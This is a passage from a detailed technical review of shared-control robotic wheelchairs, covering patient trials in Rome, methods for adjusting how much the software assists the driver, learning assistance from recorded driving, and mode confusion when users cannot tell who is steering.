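The group tested the chair, a converted Meyra model called CARMEN, at Fondazione Santa Lucia, a rehabilitation hospital in Rome. In July 2007, 30 in-patients with no experience of powered wheelchairs drove it. They averaged 23.5 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a test of cognition, which is just under the usual threshold for dementia. They averaged 64 out of 100 on the Barthel index, which rates independence in daily activities. On both scales, the patients ranged from hardly impaired to severely impaired.

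Each patient drove along a corridor in both directions, with and without collaborative control. With it, they also drove into and out of a room at least twice, through a door about 90 cm wide. Everyone finished. Entering the room was harder than leaving it because the driver had to choose when to turn, and many stopped at that point to work out a way in.

Doctors did not let anyone attempt the door without help, so the trial has no unassisted runs to compare there, where help matters most. A safeguard layer prevented collisions in every run, so collision counts don't distinguish assisted from unassisted driving either. The remaining measure, efficiency, rose in the corridor for every patient. But the controller also uses efficiency to weight the commands, so the rise is weaker evidence than a saving in time or effort would be.

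Across all the runs, safety averaged 95%, smoothness 79% and directness 57%. Urdiales and colleagues attribute the low directness partly to the lack of a marked route, which left people free to drive as they liked. A low directness score may therefore reflect the driver's choice of path rather than a lack of skill.

Patients reached their destination 6.9 seconds sooner on average after their first try. In-patient 5 at first took 196 seconds and travelled 24.7 m to get into the room, but later took 54 seconds and travelled 11 m. No group practised unassisted, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from the help.

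A second trial took place in Casa Agevole, a model home with adapted bathrooms on the hospital's grounds. Urdiales García, Fernández-Carmona and colleagues report in *Wheelchair collaborative control for disabled users navigating indoors* that all 18 volunteers finished a complex path with assistance. Volunteers performed the task significantly better with collaborative control (p = 0.016), and users and caregivers liked it.

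The usual setting of k = 0.5 did not give everyone enough help. Fernández-Carmona and colleagues describe an 82-year-old woman with severe cognitive impairment, who scored 3.1 out of 30 on the cognition test. She steered into the frame of the first door and kept pushing forward. With k at 0.5, her commands scored poorly but still had enough weight to take the chair into the frame again. With k at 0.25, she completed the route in 35 seconds. An 84-year-old man with much better cognition, who was stressed by the unfamiliar chair, also needed the lower setting. So a person still had to choose the general level of help, even though the software scored the user's commands from moment to moment.

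Surprisingly, patients with better physical and cognitive skills usually did worse than the others, according to the group's project summary, *carmen abstract*. They noticed that the chair wasn't doing quite what they asked and fought it, sometimes steering at a wall to show that it wasn't obeying them. Their efficiency fell as they went on, and they often complained that the chair wasn't working properly. In the trial with 30 patients, two people with severe physical disabilities but good cognition also fought the chair, and the angle between their commands and its motion was about twice the average.

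These patients had reason to object, since the chair was not following their commands. The software scored their resistance as poor driving and reduced their influence over the chair, giving them more reason to resist.

### Steering for the desk counts as bad driving

The directness score needs a target. When a route planner is running, it supplies the target, usually the next turn on the route. A user who wants to go somewhere else then scores badly however well they steer.

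In the doorway-and-desk case, suppose the route leads through the doorway and the software reads the user's command as 45 degrees to the right. With every C at 1, the command scores 0.46 for both smoothness and directness. If the user's and the planner's commands both score 0.8 for safety, the user's efficiency is 0.57 and the planner's is 0.93. If the desk had been the target, the same joystick push would have had an efficiency of 0.75.

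With k at 0.5, the chair then reaches the wall about 20 cm to the right of the doorway's centre. An equal average would have taken it 27 cm to the right, so scoring the commands moves the chair further from what the user wanted. With k at 0.25, the chair ends up only 9 cm to the right and might well go through the door. Patients who get a low k because of poor cognition are also the least likely to work out what has gone wrong.

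The Málaga chair can also run without a route. The target is then the chair's own average heading over a short period, which gets shorter the more the path curves. Turning towards the desk lowers the directness score only at first, because the chair has been driving straight. If the user keeps turning, the average catches up and the score recovers. The score therefore rewards steady driving in any direction and penalises swaying. However, a separate routine in the planner steers through any door it detects in front of the chair, so the pull towards the doorway remains.

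Parking at the desk lowers the score again, because a user who drives squarely at it is steering straight at the nearest obstacle and gets zero for safety. Even a perfect approach can't score more than 0.67. None of the tasks described for the Rome trials involved pulling up to a desk, and everyone was heading for a destination that the researchers had set. The trials therefore show how the method treats people who drive badly towards the right place, but not how it treats a good driver who wants to go somewhere else.

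### Judging the user over a longer period

Scores that change from moment to moment can also take control away from a good driver after a single spasm, or give it to someone who is lost after a lucky push. Later versions of the Málaga system adjusted k itself according to recent driving. *Efficiency based modulation for wheelchair driving collaborative control* (Urdiales, Fernandez-Carmona and colleagues, 2010) bases k on the user's efficiency over a moving window of time, so people who have been driving well get more control.

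If the window is ten seconds long and a spasm cuts the user's efficiency from 0.8 to 0.3 for one second, the average falls only to 0.75. But averaging also slows the response to a real change. If a user turns away from the planned route and scores badly for ten seconds, those scores still lower the average in the next stretch, even if the software has found the right goal by then.

The project summary reports a test of this idea with 12 in-patients, in a version that also imitated each user's usual way of driving. This version had the best efficiency and the least disagreement of all the group's designs, and it gave less help overall. Since two things had changed, the improvement may not be due to the window alone.

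Carlson, Leeb and colleagues, in *Online Modulation of the Level of Assistance in Shared Control Systems*, judge the driver without a target. Their difficulty score combines the number of commands per metre, the fraction of commands that the software had to block, and the time spent standing still compared with moving. Ten times a second, the software updates the level of help:

new help = 0.99 × old help + 0.1 × difficulty

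Difficulty and help both have a maximum of 1. If difficulty jumps to 1, help rises from zero to full in about a second. If difficulty then drops to zero, help takes seven seconds to fall by half. In practice it falls more slowly, because the software calculates all three measures over the whole drive so far. Quick help and slow release make sense for someone in trouble. But a user who gets help by mistake two seconds from a doorway will reach it before the help fades.

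Eighteen people steered a simulated robot with two keys, one for left and one for right, and for half the route they also had to click on cartoon rats. The median level of help rose from 0.69 to 0.985 when the rats appeared, so the measure responds to a distracted driver. It may respond too strongly, since a steady difficulty of only 0.1 produces full help with these settings. Without the rats, average help ranged from 0.35 to 0.91 across drivers.

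Drivers finished the course in a median of 464 seconds with adaptive help and 537 seconds with a "virtual bumper" that only blocked collisions. They also gave fewer commands and reported less workload with adaptive help. This is good evidence for help with steering, but no condition kept steering help at a constant level, so the experiment can't show that adapting the level caused the improvement.

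The problem at the desk remains even without a target. A user who keeps correcting a planner that is heading for the doorway gives more commands per metre, and a user who edges up to the desk has more commands blocked and stands still more often. All three raise the level of help.

### Comparing the user with other drivers

An efficiency of 50% might be excellent in a cramped bathroom and poor in an empty corridor. *Reactive adapted assistance for wheelchair navigation based on a standard skill profile* (Fdez-Carmona, Urdiales and Sandoval) therefore compares the user with other people in the same kind of place. Over three years, more than 80 volunteers, most of them in-patients, drove the chair in Rome without steering help. The software sorts recordings of these drives into 32 local situations by the obstacles, the target and the chair's heading. For each situation, it stores a typical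 command and its efficiency, which ranges from 36% in the hardest situation to 99% in the easiest.

When the user's efficiency matches the figure stored in the profile, k is 0.5. A user who does better than the profile gets more control, and one who does worse gets less. A user who scores 50% therefore gets extra control in the hardest situation and extra help in the easiest. Using patients as the standard is sensible, because nearly every user would appear to need help nearly all the time if compared with healthy drivers.

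Nine in-patients drove the same path both with k fixed at 0.5 and with k set by the profile. The averages below come from their individual results.

| | Fixed k | k from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 35% | 65% |
| Time | 132 s | 52 s |
| Planner's contribution | 67% | 55% |
| Disagreement | 15% | 1% |

All nine were faster with the profile, though one by less than a second. The biggest change was in a man with good cognition who had been resisting the chair's control. His time fell from 190 to 45 seconds and his disagreement from 21.5% to 0.8%.

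These gains look too large to be explained by the change in how help was given. With the profile, k averaged 49%, almost the same as the fixed setting, and it varied little during a run. Fdez-Carmona and colleagues argue that the help came at better times and changed less abruptly, which may explain part of the gains. But with k fixed, seven of the nine scored about 30% or less, far below the scores of 30 similar patients in the earlier trial with the same setting. The paper also labels the results in one table "emulations", and the group had built a simulator of its patients, so some of the runs may have been simulated. The idea deserves a larger trial, preferably with the order of the two conditions randomised.

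The profile doesn't help a user who has changed their mind, because it still measures progress towards the stored target. If that target is the door and the user is now heading for the desk, the profile compares them with people who were heading for the door.

### Detecting tiredness and strain

Comparing drivers with their own earlier driving avoids this problem. Bell and colleagues used the way a driver corrects small disturbances to tell a hallway from a room, and noted that this method resembles one for monitoring visual fatigue. A wheelchair's software could in principle record how its user reacts when rested and detect later changes. It would still have to distinguish fatigue from a move into a more crowded room, and their experiment tested only the effect of the surroundings.

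Other engineers measure the body directly. Fernández-Carmona and colleagues clipped a pulse sensor to five healthy people driving a laboratory robot and set k at 25%, 50% or 75%, giving the driver less control when their heart beat faster. Efficiency was higher than they expected from a fixed k. However, heart rate hardly changed for most of the drive, and knowing that their control depended on how they drove made people both more attentive and more nervous. A nervous user could lose control because of a faster pulse, and then become more nervous as a result. A pulse can also speed up because someone is pleased to be driving.

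*ROS 4 healthcare* (Manríquez-Cisterna, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair that uses heart rate only to adjust its speed. The chair demonstrates a software framework that lets robots use readings from medical sensors and wearables, so it shows that the connection works, but not that users benefit. Changing only the speed is still a sensible limit, because if the software misreads the user's pulse, the chair goes too fast or too slowly but still goes where the user steers.

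Efficiency doesn't distinguish difficulty in moving the joystick from disagreement about the destination, but muscle signals might. Yang and colleagues recorded five arm muscles while two members of their laboratory drove forward, backward, left and right. Models trained on one person each recognised that person's manoeuvres 90% and 95% of the time. A shared model was right 80% of the time and mistook more than half the left turns for driving forward. The team plans to give the software less weight when the muscles show a normal, deliberate movement and more when they don't.

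Under that rule, a user who pushes firmly towards the desk would keep control even though the planner would steer differently, which would not happen under any of the efficiency scores. But neither driver had an impairment, and the test identified which manoeuvres they were making, not whether they were having difficulty or getting tired. Someone with spasticity may have muscle signals that never look normal, and would need a model based on their own best driving.

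### When the user adapts to the help

All these systems measure the user while helping, and the help changes how the user drives. Suppose a user would score 80% alone, and the software supplies the missing 20% as help. If every 10 points of help make the user careless enough to score 5 points lower, the software responds with more help, until it supplies 40% and the user scores 60%. If every 10 points of help lower the score by 9 points, the help increases until the software has all the control.

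People do relax in this way. In the bubble-popping game from Aronson and Short (2024), *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, 24 people played with no help, with an equal blend of their commands and the software's, and with the software controlling all the motion and using their key presses only to guess the target. With the blend, many aimed roughly at a cluster of bubbles and left the fine steering to the software. With the software in control, ten of the 24 described pressing keys more or less at random. They also popped the most bubbles that way, so pressing at random was reasonable. But software that measured skill from their commands would have classed them as unable to steer.

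The same researchers ran a harsher test in a public walkway. Thirty passers-by used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a cup of sweets, while the software pulled the arm towards points where there was no cup. When the user and the software had equal control, users succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts. Those who had struggled then got a slower arm and 80% of the control, and succeeded in 61 of 64. Everyone picked up a cup at least once in eight attempts, and success rose slightly with practice.

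People can therefore learn to steer against wrong help, at least when it is consistently wrong. Help that keeps changing is harder to learn. Some participants also began by moving the arm to see how it responded. A new wheelchair user might well do the same, and all the skill measures above would count this as bad driving.

In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, Aronson and Short (2024) mathematically model the assistance as part of the machine the user steers, with its own memory, and ask what the user must do to move it. In systems that infer a goal, the longer the user has been heading for one goal, the more effort it takes to change the system's goal to another. Some motions also become impossible, whatever the user does with the controls.

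In the user model from the Bayesian example, each "forward" command multiplies the odds in favour of the doorway by about 5, and each "right" command divides them by 8. If the doorway and the desk start out equally likely, a user who has given 10 forward commands needs 9 right commands to make the desk the likelier goal, and a user who has given 20 needs 17.

Aronson and Short's remedy is a leak, which gradually reduces the weight of old evidence. If the software keeps only 80% of the accumulated evidence (measured as the logarithm of the odds) at each step, three commands to the right are enough to change its guess, however many forward commands came before. The drawback, as with a minimum probability for each goal, is that a few slips of the hand can undo a correct guess. Designers who judge skill over time face the same trade-off when they decide how long bad driving should count against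 the user.

The robot can also estimate how willing the user is to adapt. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a robot that guides people towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, but follows their preference if they won't adapt. In their experiment, teams did better than when the robot always followed the person's preference, and people's trust in the robot stayed high. This approach could suit a wheelchair choosing between two routes to the same room, but it would be wrong for choosing the room, because giving in to the chair doesn't change where the user wants to go.

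The Málaga group found that users can also learn from the chair's speed. Healthy volunteers drove a complicated route blindfolded, and said afterwards that the joystick felt harder to push in the wrong direction, although it had no motors. The chair slowed down when their steering differed from the planner's, and they steered towards whatever made it go faster. The project summary suggests that this may help people with severe cognitive disabilities to remember where they were going. But if a user wants to reach a desk and the planner's route leads elsewhere, the change in speed would just as readily teach them that the desk is the wrong way.

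Farhadi and colleagues still list robust methods for this mutual adaptation among the open problems of the field in 2025.

### Help that fades and help that stays

If too much help prevents learning, the software should withdraw it gradually. The "guidance hypothesis" in movement research gives some grounds for this. It holds that people who get too much guidance never learn to correct their own errors, and *A robotic wheelchair trainer* (Marchal-Crespo, Furumasu and Reinkensmeyer, 2010) cites several studies that support it.

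One training wheelchair follows a black line on the floor while its motorised joystick moves the child's hand in the right direction. The child chooses the speed and tries to catch a small robot. At each update, the software multiplies the stiffness of the guidance by 0.9976, so after seven and a half minutes the joystick pushes with about a fifth of its original force for the same error.

Twenty-two children without impairments drove for ten minutes each. Half had no guidance. The other half had fading guidance for most of the session but drove unguided at the start and end, and their steering improved significantly more. An eight-year-old girl with cerebral palsy improved more than the unimpaired children, but she was the only child with an impairment in the study, and her chair had different settings.

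The result is encouraging because simple guidance has often failed to help people learn. The trial showed that fading guidance can be better than none, but it had no group with constant guidance, so it couldn't show whether the fading mattered. It also measured learning within a single session, and the guidance faded on a schedule, whether or not the child was ready. In an earlier simulator study by the same laboratory, guidance that adjusted to the driver's performance also taught steering better than unguided practice, apparently because it helped people learn when to begin a turn.

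Reducing help lowers performance while the person is learning. *An Assist-as-Needed Control Strategy Based on a Subjective Intention Decline Model* describes tests of a rehabilitation robot in which software that monitored users for fatigue and dependence on the robot applied 65% less force than a conventional method. The training score was 84 with the new method and 98 with the conventional one. That trade-off is reasonable in a therapy session, but most people would prefer the better performance for everyday trips, such as going to the toilet.

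*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) cites research on assistive robots in which more automation improved task success but made people feel less in control. Some users will accept a few more bumps to do the driving themselves, and software can't infer that preference from how efficiently they drive.

Direct comparisons of fading and constant help in wheelchairs are hard to find. Even Xu and colleagues' 2025 study, which compared manual, autonomous and shared driving in 21 unimpaired people, did not vary how the help changed over time. Until someone runs that trial, the choice has to depend on what the chair is for. Fading help suits a child or a stroke patient who is expected to improve, with a therapist watching the results. Constant help suits someone whose abilities are stable, because they can learn exactly what the chair will do. For a person with a progressive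 disease, fading would reduce the help as their need for it grew. It seems better for that person and a clinician to review k every few months than for the chair to change it during a trip.

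## Learning how to share control from driving data

Nearly every rule described so far contains numbers set by hand, such as the probabilities in NavChair's tables or the confidence at which Carlson and Demiris's chair starts to help. Software can instead estimate such numbers from recorded driving. The software can learn how to drive through a place, how the user tends to move, or when and how much to help, depending on whose driving the designer records.

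Poon, Cui and colleagues took the first approach in *Learning from Demonstration for Locally Assistive Mobility Aids*. They recorded an able-bodied expert's joystick commands and the matching sensor readings indoors, then trained a mobility aid on them to give short-term driving assistance without a map. The software learns how a good driver moves, but it still has to infer which movement the user wants. In *Investigating Learning Assistance by Demonstration for Robotic Wheelchairs*, Schettino, Santos and Mercorelli (2025) point out that someone with impaired hand control may give commands unlike any in an expert's recordings.

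### More freedom where demonstrations vary

In *Using Machine Learning to Blend Human and Robot Controls for Assisted Wheelchair Navigation*, Goil, Derry and Argall leave the steering to an ordinary planner and use recorded drives only to decide how far the user may depart from the planner's steering. The more a demonstrator's turning rate varied in similar surroundings, the wider the range of rates that is probably acceptable there.

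1. A person drives a simulated wheelchair through four doorway layouts, six times each. The software records the turning rate, the forward speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle on the left, in front and on the right.
2. A Gaussian mixture model, here a combination of three bell curves, summarises the recordings. Given new distances and a speed, it estimates the spread of turning rates, separately for left and right.
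3. When the user presses a button for help, the software finds the doorway and the planner steers through it.
4. The user's share of the turning rate is exp(−d/σ), where d is the difference between the user's and the planner's turning rates and σ is three times the learned standard deviation. The forward speed is a plain average.

If the user asks for a turn rate that differs from the planner's by d, the chair's turn rate therefore changes by only d × exp(−d/σ). With σ at 0.3 rad/s, asking for an extra 0.3 rad/s adds 0.11 rad/s, asking for 0.5 adds 0.09 and asking for 1 adds only 0.04. The change is largest, at 37% of σ, when d equals σ, and larger requests have less effect. This is useful during a spasm but bad for someone who has learned to exaggerate turns to make the chair go where they want.

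Goil and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, using deliberately hard left and right commands, and report no trial with a group of participants. The chair never collided. Compared with a formula based on speed and distance to obstacles, the method gave the user more control when leaving the doorway but less when approaching it, where the floor was open but the demonstrations had varied little. Little variation can mean that other turns are dangerous or only that nobody tried them, and the recordings don't show which. More demonstrations would help, though the researchers accept that collecting them becomes impractical for many kinds of place.

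The way the software picks σ also has a weakness, because it uses the spread for the direction in which the planner is turning. If the planner turns left, away from a wall, and the user steers right, varied left turns in the recordings give the user more freedom to steer toward the wall.

### Predicting the user's next movement

Robot Trajectron V2, from Song and colleagues, learns how the user behaves. It combines two probabilities:

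p(i | u, c) ∝ p(u | i) × p(i | c)

Here i is the movement the user intends, u is the command and c is the context. The prior, p(i | c), is the learned part. It predicts the next movement from the surroundings and the path so far, and can include several possibilities, such as passing an obstacle on either side. The likelihood, p(u | i), describes how noisy the input device is.

1. A neural network learns to continue recorded paths.
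2. The network then practises on imagined paths. A path earns +1 for reaching any goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle, and training makes the high-scoring paths more likely.
3. During driving, each command raises the probability of the movements that fit it.
4. An optimiser samples sequences of movements, rules out those that would collide and carries out the first step of the most probable one left.

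Steps 2 and 4 make a large difference. When the network drove by itself in simulation after imitation alone, it reached a goal in 28% of runs, because its training examples were all successful paths that never ran into trouble. The full training raised this to 93%. With the optimiser added, the network reached a goal in all 100 runs without a collision.

The group then tested the software with 26 novices, who steered a virtual robot with four arrow keys, and with monkeys, which steered one through electrodes implanted in their brains. The group has not yet tried the software on a real wheelchair. The table shows the share of trials that succeeded.

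| Test | No assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| 26 people, keyboard | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Two monkeys, fixed obstacle | 42.0% | 71.5% |
| One monkey, obstacle appears on the way | 57.1% | 79.4% |
| One monkey, target moves on the way | 79.7% | 67.4% |

People collided in 5.4% of trials without assistance and in none with this assistance. But in 2.7% of the assisted trials they used up their 100 permitted key presses, because the software overrode them or held the robot near the wrong goal. Nineteen of the 26 participants still liked this assistance best. Only one preferred the other kind tested, which combined hindsight optimisation with repelling forces and had slightly more collisions than no assistance.

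The most important result for a wheelchair is in the last row of the table, where the target moved when the robot was about halfway to it. By then the software's confidence in the old target was often high enough to override the monkey's late turn. Help that improves driving towards a fixed goal can evidently make it harder to change destination.

### Copying a human helper

In *When and How to Help*, Soh and Demiris recorded a helper's assistance instead of the user's driving. The helper watches the user and takes over with a wireless joystick when needed. Meanwhile, the software trains two models. One estimates the probability that the helper would take over in the current situation, and the other predicts the helper's command. Both use the user's command, the chair's speed, and distance readings from 15 segments of a laser scan. When the probability reaches 50%, the predicted command replaces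 the user's.

Twelve able-bodied adults tried this on a real children's wheelchair. To imitate an impairment, the software limited how sharply they could turn right.

| Lap | Average time |
|---|---|
| Normal control | 48.5 s |
| Limited right turns | 76.7 s |
| Limited, with the human helper | 44.6 s |
| Limited, with learned help | 56.1 s |

The published "speedup of 137%" is the ratio of 76.7 to 56.1, so learned help cut the time by 27%. That is impressive after one helped lap, but practice probably accounts for part of the gain, because everyone drove the laps in the same order on the same course. Even with limited turns, people with the human helper beat their own first lap.

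In *Learning Shared Control by Demonstration for Personalized Wheelchair Assistance* (Kucukyilmaz and Demiris, 2018), the user and a remote helper steer the chair together, and the helper never takes over. Each person has a force-feedback joystick, and virtual springs connect the two joysticks so that each person can feel the other. With the published spring settings, the chair's command settles at a third of the sum of the two stick positions. A user pushing fully forward gets two-thirds of the maximum command if the helper does the same, and one-third if the helper's stick stays in the centre.

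Twenty-four able-bodied people drove a real wheelchair. Half had a human helper throughout, and the others had software trained on a single helped lap. Laps took significantly longer with the software, but the average distance from obstacles was similar. The springs may be one reason laps were slower, because the chair also slows down when the software pushes less than the helper would. The study compared the software only with a human helper, so it can't show whether either was better than driving alone.

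The software also copied how much the helper intervened. After learning from a lap in which an experienced helper did little, it predicted less help than she gave later. It tended to predict stronger help after a lap in which the same helper was dominant. A nervous relative who takes over at every table would teach the chair to do the same. Recording several laps, preferably with more than one helper, would reduce the influence of one person's habits.

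### What reinforcement learning needs from the user

In reinforcement learning, the software can learn without a helper to copy. It tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and gradually changes its actions to get higher rewards. Robot Trajectron V2's imagined practice works this way, but no user takes part and the reward does not depend on what the user wants. The software would receive +1 for driving through the doorway even if the user wanted to go to the desk.

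To learn how to assist, the software needs a user's reactions. Song and colleagues note that methods that learn this way make fewer assumptions about people and places, but typically need a lot of driving with a person in control. If the software needed 1,000 attempts at a doorway, at 30 seconds each, the user would spend more than eight hours on them, and the early attempts would be the worst. Some researchers train the software on a simulated user instead, but this works only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like the real one. Others let the software choose freely within a set distance of the user's command, which assumes that the command is roughly right.

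The user may also have to rate the help. Argall points out in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines* that users are seldom robotics experts and have impairments that can make giving feedback difficult. Rating every trip by sip and puff would be tiring. Argall also observes that users overwhelmingly prefer to give up as little control as possible. A reward for fast, collision-free trips would push the software to take more control, so the reward needs a penalty for overriding the user, and somebody has to choose the size of that penalty.

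The software can also learn too fast. Argall argues that users must still be able to predict what the chair will do and when it will take control.

### Drivers and places missing from the data

None of the people in these trials had a reported impairment, and most of the training data came from able-bodied drivers or from software. Robot Trajectron V2 learned from a million simulated paths that a route planner produced. In some trials it blocked people from moving as they wanted, which Song and colleagues attribute to the planner's paths rarely including those movements.

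Schettino and colleagues measured how a model trained on one driver's data affects a different driver. They simulated five drivers, each with a different invented hand impairment, and trained a separate model for each. All five drivers did better with their own models. One driver's lap time fell from 326 to 248 seconds, compared with 179 seconds without the impairment. But when two of the drivers swapped models, their laps took 31% and 36% longer than with no help, and the chair often went into the wrong room.

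Even the good results are probably optimistic. The simulated helper's commands were the driver's own commands before the software distorted them, so they always reflected where the driver wanted to go, which a real helper has to guess. The simulated impairments also stayed the same over time, unlike many real tremors and spasms.

A model can also do badly in a new building. Schettino and colleagues trained one on a single route through a course, then tested it on that route, on another route through the same course, and on a separate course. Only the test on the separate course showed that the model was coming to rely on details of the training course. Training on two courses, with the same total amount of data, made its predictions more accurate in a new place. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer tested the chair somewhere it had never been.

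Small mistakes also accumulate, because each one changes the situation the chair is in next. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second, and each has a 1% chance of taking the chair into a situation unlike any in the recordings. The chance of this happening within five seconds is about 40%. One remedy is to let the model drive while a person supplies the correct command wherever it goes wrong. This takes a lot of the person's time, but takeovers, like the 1,117 that Huang and colleagues used for retraining, provide some of the same information.

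### A model that knows only doorways

In the doorway-and-desk case, suppose a model has trained almost entirely on doorway runs. Near the doorway, it predicts a turning rate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 rad/s, and its assumed joystick noise is 0.2 rad/s. Song and colleagues' update then gives the user's command a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or 20%. If the user commands the desk curve of −0.5 rad/s, the chair turns at only −0.1 rad/s and reaches the wall about 10 cm to the right of the doorway's centre. To get the full curve, the user would have to command 2.5 rad/s, well above the 1.57 rad/s limit of Carlson and Demiris's chair.

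The model has treated a deliberate turn as noise because the standard deviation of its prediction is too small. If it were 0.4 rad/s, the user's command would have a weight of 80%, and a command of 0.63 rad/s would be enough to follow the desk curve.

Keeping unlikely movements in the model also helps. Suppose the model gives the desk curve a 1% probability, with the same small spread as the straight path. If it allows for the joystick's noise, one command for that curve raises the probability to 11%, a second to 60% and a third to 95%. At ten commands a second, this takes less than a third of a second, but an equally long spasm would have the same effect. If a movement starts with zero probability, no command can raise it, and the same is true of a goal missing from a list. Song and colleagues reward their network for keeping its predictions varied, but it still became overconfident about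 wrong goals.

In *Demonstration and Imitation of Novel Behaviors under Safety Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall describe a separate safety layer that has no information about the task and intervenes only when the system's safety is in doubt. It can therefore keep working when the learned model has the wrong goal. Soh and Demiris likewise ran conventional collision avoidance underneath their learned help. But a collision check can't correct the goal. The drivers who swapped models spent less time freeing themselves from collisions than with no help, but they still ended up in the wrong rooms.

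A few recorded drives to the desk would fix this case, and Goil and colleagues needed only six for each doorway layout. But the user will eventually want to go somewhere with no recorded drives, and there the software should give the joystick more weight as its predictions become less reliable.

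## Telling the user who is steering

Giving the joystick more weight helps only if the user can tell that the software has been steering. Otherwise, the user may resist help that is working properly or wait for help that has stopped. This mismatch between what the user believes the chair is doing and what it is doing is called mode confusion. Lankenau (2001), in *Avoiding Mode Confusion in Service Robots*, gives the example of a cordless phone. If it rings in someone's hand, they press a button to answer. If it rings in its cradle, lifting it answers the call, so someone who then presses the button out of habit hangs up on the caller.

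### Rolland and the unseen obstacle

Lankenau worked on Rolland, the Bremen Autonomous Wheelchair, which has 27 sonar sensors, a laser scanner and a top speed of 84 cm/s. Its software brakes in an emergency and otherwise steers smoothly round obstacles. To choose which side of an obstacle to pass, it projects the path the user is steering with the joystick. If that path runs to the left of a door's right-hand post, the chair goes through the door. If the user steers directly at an obstacle, the software assumes they want to approach it and doesn't change the steering. This rule suits the doorway-and-desk case, because the user can drive straight at the desk until the emergency brake acts.

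The rule works less well when the user hasn't seen the obstacle. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, point out that the back of the chair swings out on a curve and can hit something beside the chair but behind the user's head. The sensors detect the object, the software changes the chair's motion, and the user feels a swerve or a sudden stop for no visible reason. The user might naturally take this for a fault and steer back. The software may then interpret the correction as a wish to approach the obstacle or pass it on the other side.

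Rolland's developers had already fixed a related problem. After a detour, the chair faces a new direction, but a user who didn't notice the detour is still holding the joystick as before. Rolland therefore turns back to its original heading by itself, so the user can get along a crowded corridor by pointing the joystick forward.

Bredereke, in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, lists an exception that also causes confusion. After a detour, the chair doesn't turn back to its old heading if the joystick has moved, which happens when the user steers against the swerve. If the detour turned the chair 20 degrees and the user then points the joystick forward again, just as before the detour, the chair will be about a metre off its old line after 3 m.

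### Comparing the chair with the user's idea of it

Bredereke and Lankenau turned this kind of mismatch into something a computer can search for. They describe the chair twice, once as the user's senses report it and once as the user expects it to behave. Both descriptions consist of events, such as a push on the joystick or a change in the chair's motion. A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the chair may refuse to perform next. There is no mode confusion if

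traces(perceived chair) ⊆ traces(user's model), and
failures(perceived chair) ⊆ failures(user's model)

In other words, the chair never does anything the user's model rules out, and always does what the model requires. The model may also allow things the chair never does. For example, a user who knows that the chair might pass a post on either side isn't surprised whichever side it takes.

The comparison leaves out details that don't matter for safety. For example, it reduces speeds between −42 and 84 cm/s to "standstill", "slow" and "fast". A mode here means whatever the chair might do next that matters for safety, whether or not it has a name in the software.

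A chair with two states illustrates the method. In the "following" state, pushing the joystick forward drives the chair straight ahead. In the "avoiding" state, the same push makes it turn left around an obstacle. The user can't see the obstacle and believes that the chair always goes where the joystick points, at no more than the requested speed.

| Design | What the user perceives after pushing forward | Does the user's model allow it? |
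|---|---|---|
| No signal | Straight on | Yes |
| No signal | Left turn | **No** |
| Light comes on when avoiding | Straight on, light off | Yes |
| Light comes on when avoiding | Left turn, light on | Yes, once the user knows what the light means |
| Chair may slow or stop, but never turns by itself | Straight on at the requested speed | Yes |
| Chair may slow or stop, but never turns by itself | Straight on more slowly, or a stop | Yes |

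The light removes the divergence by showing the hidden state, while the changed rule prevents the unexpected turn. With the changed rule, the user needs no explanation but loses the help with steering.

A mismatch can also begin well before anyone notices it. In a small example from Bredereke and Lankenau, the machine and the user's model of it diverge at the second input but behave identically until the fourth. On Rolland, moving the joystick during a detour has the same delayed effect, because the user can notice the missing turn only once the obstacle is behind the chair.

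### What the search found, and for whom

For the full analysis, Lankenau wrote down his own expectations as an experienced Rolland driver. A program then compared them with a description of the chair's behaviour, in a search covering roughly 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions. It found two problems that were new to him and Bredereke, even though he had seen the source code:

- He had come to assume that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped. In fact, the user can turn them while the chair is standing still, which may be the only way to start a curve tight enough to miss an obstacle.
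- People feel the joystick move almost at once but take longer to feel the chair accelerate. A user can therefore give a second command before noticing any response to the first.

Bredereke and Lankenau propose a light to signal the unseen obstacle. In the computer analysis, however, they resolved that confusion by adding to the user's model that he couldn't see behind him. This satisfies the definition, but a driver who knows there might be an obstacle still doesn't know whether there is one. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that such knowledge does little good, because the user then has to keep several possibilities in mind.

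The program then proved that no further confusions existed. The proof covers one expert's account of his own expectations, which may change as he learns or forgets. A model based on the chair's manual would apply to more people, provided they had read it. Instead of a formal model of the user, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a large language model to predict and explain how the user's understanding of the situation differs from the robot's model of it. This should be much easier to apply to a new user, but it can't rule out every confusion as an exhaustive search can.

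### Blending hides the change

A light or a beep could announce NavChair's automatic mode changes. A linear blend has no named mode for the user to misread, but also nothing obvious to announce when the planner's share changes. It still has modes under the Bremen definition, because two values of α count as different modes if the difference matters for safety.

Suppose the user wants to turn at 0.4 rad/s while the planner steers straight ahead. With the planner's share at 20%, the user has to request 0.5 rad/s. If the share rises to 50%, the chair turns more slowly until the user requests 0.8 rad/s. If the share then falls back to 20%, the same joystick position turns the chair at 0.64 rad/s, 60% faster than the user wanted. Users who don't know that the share is changing may conclude that they are steering badly or that the motors are faulty. Some of the patients in Rome, whose chair used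 a form of blending, complained that it wasn't working properly.

An abrupt switch of control is more startling than blending, but it happens at a definite moment that the user can connect with a cause. Blending therefore needs feedback at least as much as switching does, and the feedback has to be continuous or draw attention to the changes that matter.

### Feeling the correction

The user feels a force on the joystick through the hand that is steering, so they don't have to look or listen for it. The Rennes joystick, for example, resists being pushed towards an obstacle. *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs* (2017) cites several other papers on haptic feedback (feedback through touch) for powered wheelchairs, so the idea is not new.

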